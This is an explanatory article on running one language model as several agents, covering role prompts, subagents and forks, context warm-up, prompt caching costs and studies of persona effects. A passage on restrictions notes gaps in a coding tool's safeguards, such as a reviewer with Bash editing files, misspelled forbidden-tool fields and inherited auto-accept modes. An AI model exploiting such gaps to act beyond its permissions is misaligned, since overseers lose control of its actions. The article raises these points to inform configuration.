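# Running One Language Model as Several Agents: Role Prompts, Context Warm-Up and Coordination

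## What does it mean to run one model as several agents?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers often run one model as several agents at once by opening several conversations with it, giving each its own instructions and material, and passing messages between them to coordinate the work. A coding tool may use one conversation to plan a change, another to write the code and a third to look for mistakes, with the same model generating the text in all three. Each running conversation is a thread, and engineers call it an agent once it has a job, a program that keeps calling the model until the job is done, and usually some tools, such as a web search or a code interpreter.

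### Weights, tokens and context

The model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns input into output. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use does not change them. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a plain-English guide from a US congressional commission on China, defines a large language model as one that generates text by predicting the next token. A token is a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or some other short run of characters.

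Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₖ₊₁ | w₁ … wₖ), which assigns a probability to each possible next token given the tokens w₁ to wₖ. A program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating until the reply is complete.

The sequence w₁ … wₖ is the context. It contains everything the model can use besides its weights: instructions, earlier messages, files, tool results, and the part of the reply written so far. The AI company Anthropic compares it to working memory in *Context windows*.

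A system prompt is text, normally at the start of the context, in which a developer sets out how the model should behave throughout. Programming interfaces present it as a separate setting, but it reaches the model in the same sequence as the rest of the context. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) pointed out that OpenAI accepts the parts of a prompt in separate fields and then joins them into one stream of tokens. OpenAI's documentation lists the special tokens used to join them, which mark the start of each message, the break between its content and a header giving the author's role, and the end of the message. The system prompt still has a privileged status. Willison noted that Anthropic had promised its model Claude would follow instructions there more closely than later ones. A role prompt is a system prompt that gives a thread its part in a team, and a persona is one that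 describes a character or an expert rather than a job.

Only text carries over from one call to the next. *Using the Messages API* explains that Anthropic's interface is stateless, so a program must send the whole conversation with every request. When a user asks a tenth question, the program sends the first nine questions and answers again. A developer can also write the earlier answers by hand and label them as the model's. A trial feature now lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation for a few minutes between requests, so the program doesn't have to resend it, but the reply still depends on the same text. Products that seem to remember a user from one week to the next rely on written notes. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains that the model writes a note in one conversation and the product inserts it into the context of the next.

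Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the consequence with the game of twenty questions. If a player asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, the chatbot generates answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, without having settled on an object. If the player regenerates the final reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits those answers equally well. An object persists only if the model writes it down, for instance in notes the player cannot see. The same is true of a plan or a suspicion about a bug.

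### One set of weights, three threads

Calls to the same model differ only in their text, so a team can consist of one set of weights and several texts. Suppose a user wants a function that splits a restaurant bill among several people, to the cent. An orchestrator, the program or lead thread that starts the other threads and assigns their work, sets up a planner, a coder and a reviewer on the same model.

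| Thread | Role prompt | What else its context holds | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Turn the request into a short specification; write no code | The user's request | The specification |
| Coder | Write the function and run it | The specification, its own drafts, the output of test runs | The finished code |
| Reviewer | Look for cases where the code gives a wrong result | The user's request, the specification, the finished code | A list of faults, or approval |

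The coder's first version divides 100.00 by three, rounds, and returns 33.33 three times. The reviewer's context contains this code but none of the drafts that led to it, and the model, called with that context, replies that the shares add up to only 99.99. The orchestrator appends this reply to the coder's context, which already contains the role prompt, specification, drafts and test output, and calls the model with the whole context. The next version works in cents, divides 10,000 by three and adds the leftover cent to the first share, which gives 33.34, 33.33 and 33.33.

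A handoff is a message that moves work or information from one thread to another, and handoffs are the only link between the threads in this team. Suppose the user had mentioned that some bills are in yen, a currency without cents, and the planner's specification left this out. The coder would have no way to recover the fact, even though the same weights had processed it in another thread. The reviewer could still catch the omission, but only because the orchestrator had put the original request into the reviewer's context.

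Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, works in much this way. A subagent, Anthropic's term for a helper thread, starts with its own system prompt and a message from the main thread describing the task. Most subagents also load the project's standing instruction files and a snapshot of the state of the code. A subagent does not receive the earlier conversation or the files the main thread has read, unless the tool starts it as a fork, with a full copy of the main thread's context. When the subagent finishes, the main thread receives its report but not its searches and logs.

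### The formal description

Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, define an agent as a triple, n = (b, p, τ). Here b is the base model, p the system prompt that sets the agent's role, and τ the set of tools it may use. The restaurant-bill team then looks like this:

- planner = (b, p₁, ∅), where ∅ means no tools
- coder = (b, p₂, {file editor, Python interpreter})
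- reviewer = (b, p₃, {file reader})

A workflow W is a directed graph G = (N, E), where N is the set of agents and E ⊆ N × N is the set of arrows between them. An arrow can have a condition and a rule for transforming the message sent along it. In the example, one arrow goes from planner to coder and another from coder to reviewer. A third goes from reviewer back to coder, forming a loop, and applies only when the reviewer lists a fault.

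Let B(W) be the set of all base models in the workflow. If |B(W)| = 1, the workflow is a same-model team, which papers call homogeneous. If |B(W)| > 1, it is a mixed-model team, or heterogeneous. Replacing the reviewer's b with a model from another company would make the example heterogeneous, even if every prompt, tool and arrow stayed the same. Xu and colleagues observe that most existing systems are same-model teams, partly because having to pick a model for each agent makes the space of possible designs much larger.

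Agents in a single company's product do not necessarily all run on the same model. A subagent that a user defines in Claude Code runs by default on the model of the thread that starts it, but the user or the main thread can choose another. Under some subscriptions, the built-in subagent for searching code runs on a different Claude model whenever the main thread uses the model called Fable. OpenAI explains in *Subagents* that its coding tool, Codex, may choose different models for different helpers if the user does not fix one. Results from such products are therefore not automatically evidence about same-model teams.

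The triple also omits the text that builds up in an agent's context after it starts work. Two agents with the same b, p and τ can give quite different replies once their contexts have diverged.

### Three arrangements that look alike

Writers use "multi-agent" for arrangements that differ in how much text the roles share. In the restaurant-bill team, each role has its own thread, so the reviewer's output cannot depend on drafts that were never in its context.

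A single thread can instead take the roles in turn. In the method Xu and colleagues describe, a program keeps one chat history, appends the planner's role prompt as an ordinary user message and calls the model. It adds the reply to the history, then repeats these steps with the coder's role prompt, running tools where the role requires them. By the reviewer's turn, the context holds the planner's specification, each abandoned draft and any argument the coder gave for it. Xu and colleagues found that one thread working this way could match a same-model team on their tests. However, this arrangement gives the reviewer no independence from the coder's text.

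The agents can also share a single reply, in which the model writes every character's lines. The best-known version is Solo Performance Prompting, which Wang, Mao and colleagues proposed in 2023 in *Unleashing Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models* and tested on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Their prompt contains a general instruction, two worked examples and the task. The model first picks the participants, always including a leader called "AI Assistant". Each participant makes an opening remark. The leader then drafts an answer, the others criticise it, and the rounds continue until all of them approve. Wang and colleagues used a single instance of the model partly to save money, since they estimated that running several doubles or triples the cost.

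The main example of Solo Performance Prompting is a request for a short background story for a character in a Zelda video game. The story had to include the incantation of a Harry Potter spell, the name of a character beheaded in *Game of Thrones*, and the last song on the second album by the singer Jay Chou. With an ordinary prompt, the model left out the incantation and got the song wrong. With Solo Performance Prompting, it generated a persona called Jay Chou Fan, whose first remark gave the right title, "An Jing", and the finished story contained all three items. It is hard to know how much the persona helped. The remark put the title in the context before the model began the draft, and a plain instruction to list the facts first might have worked as well.

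Wang and colleagues reported gains over standard prompting on a trivia-based writing task, a word-guessing game and logic puzzles. Xu and colleagues later included the method in a test on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, using the small open model Qwen-3 8B. The model solved 84.7% of the problems with the method and 83.5% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, a difference of about two problems. The method took 32 seconds per problem, compared with under three for step-by-step reasoning. It may be poorly suited to programming because fans and experts would have little to recall there. A program also can't run the code and insert the result partway through a single reply, so the model, playing a reviewer, can approve a function that has not been run.

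### From role-play to subagents

In May 2023 Shanahan and colleagues described a chatbot as a language model inside a turn-taking program, with a prompt that sets the scene, and argued that it plays whatever character the prompt and the conversation so far imply. They called the model together with its sampling program a simulator, and the characters simulacra. That same year, several groups had such characters work together. Du and colleagues had instances of a model debate their answers to a question. Wu and Markchom (2026), in *Understanding Multi-Agent Reasoning with Large Language Models for Cartoon VQA*, describe two other systems: CAMEL, which paired two instances of GPT-3.5-turbo as user and assistant, and MetaGPT, whose agents worked as product managers, architects and engineers. In *Agentic Design Patterns Part 5, Multi-Agent Collaboration*, a letter from about 2024, the machine-learning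 teacher Andrew Ng recommended several systems to developers, including ChatDev, a virtual software company staffed by agents. Coding tools then adopted the idea. OpenAI made subagents generally available in Codex on 16 March 2026, and Willison (2026), in *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*, remarked that coding agents now widely supported the pattern. By then the reasons for using it had shifted. OpenAI and Anthropic recommend subagents largely to keep search results and logs from cluttering the main thread, which doesn't require giving a subagent a character.

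### Specialists, or one mind with several labels?

People who build these teams have held two opposing intuitions, one of which is that roles create specialists. In his letter, Ng granted that it might seem odd to speak of several agents when every call goes to the same model, but he defended the practice because many teams were getting good results with it. He also argued that models handled long, complex inputs unevenly, so it could help to limit a call to one subtask and state what matters there, such as clear and efficient code rather than highly secure code. Perhaps most important, in his view, was that thinking in roles helps developers break a large job into parts. Developers would get that benefit even if role prompts had no effect on the model's output.

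In earlier guidance, Anthropic told developers that the right role could turn Claude into a "virtual domain expert" and improve its accuracy in fields such as legal analysis. Anthropic's current *Prompting best practices* makes the more modest claim that a role focuses the model's behaviour and tone.

The contrary intuition is that giving one model several roles changes only the labels. In *What makes multi-agent LLM systems multi-agent?*, Goldberg (2024) considered a system in which a "retrieval agent" fetches documents, a "relevance agent" filters them and a "summarization agent" condenses the rest. The system would behave exactly the same if these were called three tools of a single agent. Xu and colleagues start from a similar premise, that agents on one model have identical reasoning abilities and differ only in their instructions. The simulator picture partly supports this view, because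 a character cannot draw on knowledge that is absent from both the weights and the context. A role prompt can therefore at most make some of the model's existing abilities more likely to show, and experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

Goldberg counts a system as multi-agent if each agent has persistent private state, meaning text that other agents cannot see and that still affects the agent the next time it is called. A reviewer that starts afresh on each version of the restaurant-bill function is only a function call. A reviewer meets the standard if its thread still holds its complaint about the missing cent and it can check the new version against that complaint. Different role prompts or models are irrelevant, so two identical copies would qualify if they bargained over a price and each had a limit the other could not see. Claude Code allows both kinds of reviewer. Each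 call to a subagent normally creates a new thread, but the main thread can resume an old one with its full history.

The dispute is thus mostly about role prompts and much less about separate contexts, but a typical team changes both at once. The reviewer of the restaurant-bill function has instructions that the coder lacks, and its context has never included the coder's drafts. If it finds a fault that a single thread would have missed, either difference could be the cause. Separating their effects requires a comparison that varies one and holds the other fixed.

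## How is a thread given a role and warmed up?

A developer sets up a thread by choosing the text that its context holds when work starts and the actions that the surrounding program will carry out for it. In Claude Code, one file per subagent holds most of these choices. The body of the file becomes the system prompt, and a header lists tools, permissions, documents to load and other settings. The reviewer in the restaurant-bill team might have this set-up:

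| What can differ | The reviewer's version | What holds the thread to it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Look for cases where the code gives a wrong result; do not rewrite the code | Only the model's tendency to follow instructions |
| Tools | Read and search files | The program, which runs no tool outside the list |
| Permissions | Ask the user before any action that changes something | The program, which checks each call |
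| Starting documents | The project's rules on rounding and currencies | The program loads them; the model may still neglect them |
| Earlier messages | The user's request, the specification and the finished code | The same |

The reviewer's prompt replaces Claude Code's own system prompt. Anthropic explains that the program adds only basic details such as the working directory, so the reviewer lacks the general instructions that the main thread gets. Developers can also vary settings that add no readable instructions, such as temperature, which controls how often the sampling program picks less probable tokens. The triple (b, p, τ) that Xu and colleagues use leaves out permissions, documents and temperature, so two threads with the same triple can still start out differently.

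### What the prompt asks for and what the program enforces

A role prompt changes the probabilities of the model's next tokens. It can make an action unlikely, but only the program that runs the tools can rule the action out.

Anthropic gives the example of a subagent that answers questions from a database. Its system prompt contains an instruction to refuse any request that would change the data. A script called a hook also checks every shell command before it runs. If the model tries to update a record anyway, the hook blocks the command, and a message enters the thread's context explaining that only read queries are allowed.

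Such restrictions can have gaps. Anthropic's sample code reviewer has no tools for editing or writing files, but it does have Bash, which runs shell commands that can change files. Claude Code also silently ignores any header field it doesn't recognise, so if a developer misspells the name of the field that lists forbidden tools, none of those tools are blocked. And if the user has put the main thread in a mode that accepts file edits automatically, the subagent runs in that mode too, whatever permission setting its own file specifies. To keep the reviewer's experiments away from the coder's files, a developer can give the reviewer its own working copy of the project. Claude Code then blocks commands that would direct git, the version-control program, back to the original.

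A program can stop the reviewer from editing the function, but it can't ensure that the reviewer does its job well. The reviewer may not search thoroughly for a missing cent, or may drift out of its role in a long exchange.

### Forms of warm-up

Context warm-up adds further text to the thread before its task. Given a role prompt r and a task x, a thread without warm-up draws its reply y from P(y | r, x). With warm-up text u, it draws from P(y | r, u, x). Warm-up doesn't change the model's weights, so u can affect the reply only while u, or text written because of it, remains in the context.

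The oldest form is sample dialogue. Before the real task, the developer adds a few exchanges that show the role done well. The reviewer's context might open with an old function and a reply that gives an input on which the function fails, the result it returns and the correct result. The model tends to continue in the same manner. These examples can take up most of a role prompt. *KVFlow* (Pan, Patel and colleagues, 2025) mentions two agents whose fixed prompts, which include lengthy examples, run to more than 3,000 and 1,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* recommends using 20 or more varied examples instead of the usual one or two to improve performance, but gives no measurements.

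A thread can also start with documents. Besides the project's instruction files, Claude Code can insert the full text of up to 32 "skills", files of instructions for particular kinds of work. It can also give a subagent a folder of notes that persists between conversations, and it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main notes file into the system prompt. But the built-in subagents for searching and planning skip the project's instruction files, which keeps them fast and cheap to run. If one of them needs a rule from those files, such as a directory to ignore, Anthropic advises restating it in the handoff.

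In a third form of warm-up, the threads introduce themselves to one another before they receive any work. In the last form, the fork, a thread starts with another thread's whole history.

"Pre-warming" a cache is different from warming up a thread. To pre-warm a cache, a program sends a prompt and requests no output, so that the server has the computation for that prompt ready when a real request comes in. This makes the first reply faster but doesn't change its content.

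### TeamLLM's round of introductions

The most explicit warm-up procedure comes from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TeamLLM*, who took four roles from Meredith Belbin's theory of human teams. The Co-Ordinator runs the discussion and writes the final answer. The Plant proposes unconventional ideas, the Monitor Evaluator checks their logic, and the Implementer judges whether they are practical. Before the task, the program does the following:

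1. It creates an empty list, H, to hold the discussion.
2. It calls the Co-Ordinator with its role prompt and a warm-up prompt w, which gives O₁ = A₁(r₁ + w), and appends O₁ to H.
3. It calls the Plant with its own role prompt and the list so far, which gives O₂ = A₂(r₂ + H), and appends O₂ to H.
4. It does the same with the Monitor Evaluator and then the Implementer.

The warm-up prompt instructs the Co-Ordinator to open the session in a friendly tone and invite the members to greet one another and describe their responsibilities, without discussing the task. The number of introductions in an agent's context when it speaks ranges from none for the Co-Ordinator, which goes first, to three for the Implementer, which goes last.

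It is unclear whether any of this text is still in the contexts when the work begins. The task has six steps, and the published algorithm empties H at the start of each one. A second list carries forward only the team's final answer to each earlier step. If the algorithm was followed literally, the introductions were gone before the first step and could have had no effect. But the published formulas may be incomplete, because they leave out the scenario the threads are meant to discuss, which must have reached them somehow. If each thread also kept its own chat history, the introductions would have stayed in its context. Even then, they would have added little information, because every role prompt already lists the other members.

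Wang and colleagues tested the team on ten future scenarios, such as plastic pollution around Hawaii in 2035. For each scenario, the team had to list up to eight challenges, choose and restate the most important one, propose up to eight solutions, write five criteria, rank the solutions by them, and turn the top-ranked solution into an action plan. Two trained experts scored each response out of 186 points, and a third joined when they disagreed too much. Each team ran on a single model, and the baseline was one thread of the same model without the team procedure.

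| Model | Single thread | TeamLLM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 105.85 | 128.55 | 22.70* |
| Qwen3 Instruct | 116.20 | 135.35 | 19.15* |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 118.60 | 136.70 | 18.10* |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 106.95 | 123.00 | 16.05* |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 107.00 | 122.85 | 15.85* |
| GPT-5 | 130.05 | 142.80 | 12.75* |
| Llama 4 Scout | 98.25 | 109.45 | 11.20 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 114.55 | 125.10 | 10.55* |
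| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 118.75 | 127.45 | 8.70 |
| Kimi K2 | 118.75 | 124.00 | 5.25 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier. The average score rose for every model, and a team of GPT-4o threads came close to a single thread of the much stronger GPT-5. Gains varied more across scenarios for the same model. For example, Kimi K2's team did worse than its single thread on three of the ten scenarios, once by 21.5 points.

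These results can't show that the warm-up helped, because the team differed from the single thread in many other ways. The team made 34 calls, five for each of the six steps and four for the introductions, while a single thread can answer with one call per step. The comparison didn't match their budgets. The team's temperatures also ranged from 0.4 for the two critics to 0.8 for the Plant, while the single thread's was 0.6.

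The Plant's role prompt also contains a request for imaginative ideas that challenge convention, which the baseline prompt lacks. This difference bears directly on the score, because originality accounts for up to 32 of the 186 points. GPT-4o's originality score in the first step rose from 1.85 to 5.5 out of 16, and a single thread with the Plant's instruction might have achieved some of that gain. Experts judged originality partly by comparing the responses within each session, but each session contained responses from only one condition, so they never compared a team's ideas directly with a single thread's.

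Wang and colleagues ran one ablation, an experiment that removes a component to see what it contributed. They removed the explicit roles and kept the same number of threads. Scores fell but stayed above the baseline, which suggests that the roles explain part of the gain and the extra rounds of work explain another part. The appendix lists a total of 300 responses across three conditions (team, baseline and this ablation), none of which leaves out only the warm-up.

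There is very little controlled evidence on warm-up alone. TeamLLM combines it with roles, extra calls and different settings, and Anthropic's advice on examples and documents comes without experiments. A proper test would hold the role prompts, tools, temperatures and number of calls fixed and add or remove only u. It would also give some threads unrelated text of the same length, to check that any benefit came from the content. Until someone runs such a test, the case for warm-up rests mostly on the fact that a thread can't use information it doesn't have. This is a good reason to load information the thread needs, such as the project's rounding rules, but it gives little support for a round of greetings.

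### Forks and fresh starts

A fresh start and a fork differ most in how much of that information they pass on. With a fresh start, the parent thread writes a brief, and whatever it leaves out is lost unless the new thread can find it in the files. Anthropic notes that such a thread may need time to gather context. A fork skips this stage because it begins with the parent's system prompt, tools, model and complete message history, and then receives its own instruction. Either way, the parent gets back only the new thread's final report.

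Qwen Code, a coding tool from the Chinese company Alibaba, offers the same choice. Its named subagents start fresh with their own prompts, and the parent waits for them to finish. According to Qwen, if the model calls a helper without naming a type, the program creates a fork, which runs in the background while the parent carries on.

In Qwen's *Fork Subagent Design*, the program assembles the copy from the parent's history, placeholder results for any tool calls still in progress, and then the fork's instruction, such as to research one question or test one change. When the parent's last message was a tool call, the program also inserts a prewritten reply in which the model appears to accept the instruction, followed by a user message reading "Begin." The reply is a very short piece of sample dialogue, included partly because the programming interface is designed for alternating user and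 model messages.

Forks can keep details that a brief would leave out. In the restaurant-bill team, a coder forked from the planner's thread would have had the user's remark about yen in its context, along with anything else the user had mentioned in passing.

Forking also copies mistakes. Suppose the planner decided early that every bill has cents, and explained why over several messages. A fork would start with both the conclusion and the argument for it, and the model tends to produce text consistent with what came before. Three forks from that point would probably all make the same assumption, so their agreement would be poor evidence that it was right. This is one reason to start a reviewer fresh, with the request and the code but none of the discussion.

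Anthropic recommends forks when a fresh thread would need too much background to be useful, or when a user wants to try several approaches from the same point. This seems sensible, but neither Anthropic nor Qwen supports its design by comparing the results of forks and fresh starts. Willison is more sceptical of specialist helpers in general and warns against dividing work among dozens of them. He argues that they are mainly useful for saving space in the main thread's context, since the main thread can review its own output if it has tokens to spare. A fork saves that space for its parent thread, but its own context starts as full as the parent's.

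### Why prompt caching needs an identical opening

Prompt caching stores part of the model's computation, so copying 100,000 tokens into every helper is less wasteful than it was until recently.

As a model processes a text, its attention layers compute two sets of numbers for each token, a key and a value, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. The key and value at position i depend only on the tokens w₁ … wᵢ. If two requests have the same first n tokens, their keys and values for those positions are also the same, so a server can store them after the first request and reuse them for the second. If the requests first differ at position j, the server has to recompute the keys and values from j onward, even where the later text is identical.

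Anthropic's servers reuse cached computation only where a new request exactly matches an earlier one from the beginning. Tool definitions come first in a request, then the system prompt, then the messages. Changing the messages leaves the cached computation for the first two usable, while changing the tool definitions makes all of it unusable. Each model has its own cache, so threads can share one only if they run on the same model. By default, entries expire after five minutes without use. Anthropic says caching does not change the model's reply.

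If the same roles recur across many tasks, the developer can put each role prompt at the start so that the server reuses the computation for the reviewer's prompt, for example, every time a reviewer runs. But memory is limited, and servers usually discard the computation that has gone unused longest. When agents run in a cycle, that is often the computation for the thread about to run next.

Pan and colleagues built KVFlow to deal with this. It uses the team's workflow to estimate how many steps remain until each agent runs. An agent that needs the output of two others, which are due in a and b steps, gets the value max(a, b) + 1. If either output is enough, the value is min(a, b) + 1. When memory runs short, KVFlow first discards the text that changes from task to task, then the role prompts of the agents with the highest values. If several agents share an opening, KVFlow ranks it by the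 agent due to run soonest. It also copies prompts from slower memory back to the graphics processor before the agents need them. KVFlow ran single workflows with large prompts up to 1.83 times as fast as SGLang, an existing serving program, using its own two-level cache, and many simultaneous workflows up to 2.19 times as fast. The single-workflow tests used randomly generated tokens as prompts, so they could measure speed but not whether the roles were useful.

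Forks need the opposite layout because they share the parent's history, which can be reused only if everything before it is unchanged. A new system prompt would change the text before that history, so a fork has to keep its parent's system prompt and receive its role in a later message. Anthropic follows the same rule when a user copies a whole Claude Code session, adding the instruction to work separately from the original in a message at the end.

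This makes roles harder to separate. A forked reviewer still has the coder's system prompt at the top of its context, and its own role is in an ordinary message, which models may give less weight. Its tool definitions must also match the parent's to keep the cache, so to make the fork read-only, the program has to leave the editing tools in the list and refuse calls to them. Neither Anthropic nor Qwen reports testing whether a role given this late works as well as one in the system prompt.

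### What three forks cost

A parent thread with 100,000 tokens of context might have three forks, one to write tests, one to update the documentation and one to look for security problems. On Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens for ordinary input, $10 for storing input in the five-minute cache and $0.20 for reading it back. The prices for Claude Opus 5.5 are $4, $5 and $0.20. If the parent has just run, its history is already in the cache, and reading it on the first call costs each fork 0.1 × $0.20 = $0.02 on either model. The table gives the cost of the first call for all three forks, leaving out their short instructions and replies.

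| How the three threads start | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Forks, with the parent's history in the cache | $0.06 | $0.06 |
| Forks, with the cache expired and one fork sent ahead | $1.04 | $0.54 |
| The same history without caching | $2.40 | $1.20 |
| The same history behind three different system prompts, each stored anew | $3.00 | $1.50 |
| Fresh starts with 2,000 tokens each, stored | $0.06 | $0.03 |

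The first calls on Fable 5.2 cost fifty times as much with the roles in the system prompts as with the roles at the end. A stored entry becomes available only once the first response has begun, so if the cache has expired and all three forks start at the same moment, each incurs the charge for storing the history and the total is again $3.00. To avoid this, when a group of agents has the same opening, Claude Code holds back all but the first for up to five seconds. Storing text carries little financial risk in any case, since the five-minute cache breaks even after a single read, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*.

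Forks cost more than the first call suggests. Because the interface is stateless, an agent resends its whole context with every call, and a fork's context includes the parent's 100,000 tokens. Across 30 calls on Fable 5.2, rereading that history would cost $1.80 for the three forks. Rereading the 2,000-token openings of three fresh threads would cost less than ten cents.

A fresh thread rarely has everything it needs in its opening, though. If it has to load 40,000 tokens of files to catch up, storing them costs $0.40, and reading them costs $0.008 on each later call. Assuming it loads them all at once, the fork's total cost is lower for the first 32 calls and higher from the 33rd. Long waits can change this comparison. If a fork spends six minutes running tests and no other thread uses the shared history in the meantime, the cache entry expires, and storing the 100,000 tokens again costs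 $1.00, as much as reading them 50 times.

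## Does a role prompt change how a thread behaves?

A role prompt could change a thread's style, what it attends to, what it chooses, and how accurate it is. Suppose the reviewer in the restaurant-bill team has the role prompt "You are a meticulous auditor." Its reports may become more formal and mention rounding and currencies more often. It may also reject code that it would otherwise have approved, and its verdicts may be right more often. Developers mostly write role prompts to get better work, but there is strong evidence only that the prompts change style, and the evidence that they improve accuracy is weak.

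### Style and self-description

Any rewording of a prompt changes a model's output a little, so a test of personas needs a control for rewording. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave seven models 162 personas and, as a control, 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". For every model and set of questions, the answers varied more between personas than between paraphrases.

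The effect of a role prompt can depend on the quality being measured and the type of question. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, put 1,140 open questions to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and had another model grade the answers out of five. Without a role, the answers averaged 4.90 for clarity and 3.64 for depth of expertise. With a more detailed role prompt, chosen by a program to suit the question, clarity fell to 4.55 and depth rose to 3.92. The answers were also longer, with more caveats and specialist terms. The changes in clarity and depth nearly cancelled out, so the overall average barely changed. Role prompts slightly improved scores on requests for advice but lowered them on requests for an explanation.

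A persona can also change how a model describes itself without changing what it does. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, personality questionnaires and then behavioural tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, each model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's contrary opinion. Prompting the models to play an agreeable character sharply raised their questionnaire scores for agreeableness but had no detectable effect on how often they switched to the user's view. A thread's description of itself as a strict reviewer is therefore poor evidence that it will reject bad code.

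### What the thread attends to

*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (Brennan and Cheong, 2026) provides the clearest example of a change in content. Brennan and Cheong built seventeen characters on one model with the same tools, memory and interface, so only the character descriptions differed. They gave each character a set of 15 prompts, ranging from factual questions to emotional support.

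Every character correctly answered the questions that had checkable answers, but they differed in what they added. When asked whether 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3, only a character written as an advanced physics student volunteered that the answer differs in a computer's floating-point arithmetic. The others mentioned this only when asked about it.

Brennan and Cheong also compared a sceptical character with a warm, earnest one on two requests for advice, one about giving honest feedback on a friend's weak novel and the other about a coworker who kept taking credit for the user's work. The replies sounded very different, but eight of the 14 pieces of advice that Brennan and Cheong listed came from both characters. On the novel, both recommended finding out whether the friend wanted feedback or reassurance, starting with what worked, and giving specific notes. On the coworker, both recommended a calm,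 direct conversation and offered nearly the same script. Only the sceptical character advised collecting evidence, taking it to a manager, and distinguishing a careless coworker from a malicious one.

Brennan and Cheong conclude that the main advice came from the shared model and that the persona shaped the extras. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Each character received each prompt only once, so a second run might have produced different extras. All the prompts also came in a single conversation, in which the characters increasingly remarked that someone was testing them.

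A much larger comparison supports the idea that roles change what an answer covers. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected real requests that assigned the model a role, and wrote a second version of each without the role. They added identical constraints to both versions, such as a required number of sentences or a fixed closing phrase. A program checked whether the answers met the constraints, and a large Qwen model graded most of the other qualities. The table shows how much the role changed the results for five of the eight models, in percentage points of each scale.

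| Model | Expert depth | Complete, usable result | Obeying the constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −29.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −30.1 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −28.9 |

In one case, a user wanted Python code to detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. The prompt without a role produced a generic prediction pipeline. When the prompt included the words "as a data scientist", the answer covered the shortage of septic patients in the data and included a warning that the large volumes of fluid normally used against sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury. The score for expert depth rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5.

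The gains in depth and completeness persisted when Ji and colleagues adjusted for answer length and when they had models from other companies regrade a sample. Claude, however, gained nothing on either measure. All eight models followed instructions less reliably with a persona, and the decline was greater for constraints on the answer's content than for those on its format. This matters in a team because the next thread or a program may need a handoff to meet an exact specification. A persona that makes a reviewer's report more expert could also make the report more likely to omit something the orchestrator requires.

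### What the thread chooses

In some settings, a role has a very large effect on decisions. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026), four threads of one model each played a different role and made one choice without seeing the others' choices. The industrialist chose whether to pollute or produce cleanly, the government whether to regulate, the environmental activist whether to campaign, and the citizen whether to buy cheap or green products. The choices give 2⁴ = 16 possible outcomes, each with a payoff for every player.

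Manoranjan and Gaikwad gave the threads either a short description of their character's identity and motives or only an instruction to act strategically. The threads also either saw the full table of payoffs or had to infer the incentives from a story. The researchers ran all four combinations on 53 scenarios, five times each, with four open models.

They counted how often the four choices formed a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player could gain by changing only its own choice. The outcome in which everyone makes the green choice was an equilibrium in 41 scenarios, including one where a heavy carbon tax made pollution unprofitable. In the other 12 scenarios, the equilibrium was the opposite outcome, with pollution, no regulation, no campaign and cheap purchases. In one of these, a trade embargo had made clean production impossible.

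In the 12 pollution scenarios, threads with personas almost never reached an equilibrium, even when they could see the payoffs. Removing the personas made no difference when the payoffs were hidden. When the threads had no personas and could see the payoffs, Qwen2.5 7B reached an equilibrium in 65% of runs and Qwen2.5 32B in 90%. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B never reached one in any condition.

These figures may make the threads look more uniform than they were, because a run counts only if all four choices fit. If each thread independently made the fitting choice 90% of the time, the group would reach the equilibrium in only about 66% of runs (0.9⁴). A score of zero could mean that a single role, such as the activist, always made the green choice. The threads without personas also kept their role labels, so the word "activist" could still have influenced that thread's choice.

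Manoranjan and Gaikwad interpret the results as personas overriding incentives. The 41 green scenarios complicate this interpretation. The table shows how often threads without personas reached an equilibrium in those scenarios.

| Model | Payoffs hidden | Payoffs visible |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 96.1% | 16.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.0% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.6% | 93.2% |

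A model that chose only by payoff should have done well in both kinds of scenario, but Qwen2.5 32B did much worse in the green ones once it could see the payoffs. Perhaps an instruction to act strategically, together with a payoff table, made selfish-looking choices more likely regardless of the payoffs. The experiment shows that the role description strongly influenced the choice, but it gives weaker evidence that the models would otherwise have calculated their interests correctly. All four models are also small and old by current standards.

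Personas had large effects here but little effect on the tasks that Han and colleagues used. One likely reason is that an environmental activist's motives clearly favor one of the two options, whereas being "agreeable" is much less closely tied to either choice in a moral dilemma. If so, a role prompt that spells out the decision, such as "reject any function whose shares do not add up to the bill", should affect a reviewer's choices more than one that describes a strict personality.

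### Ten threads and a hidden number

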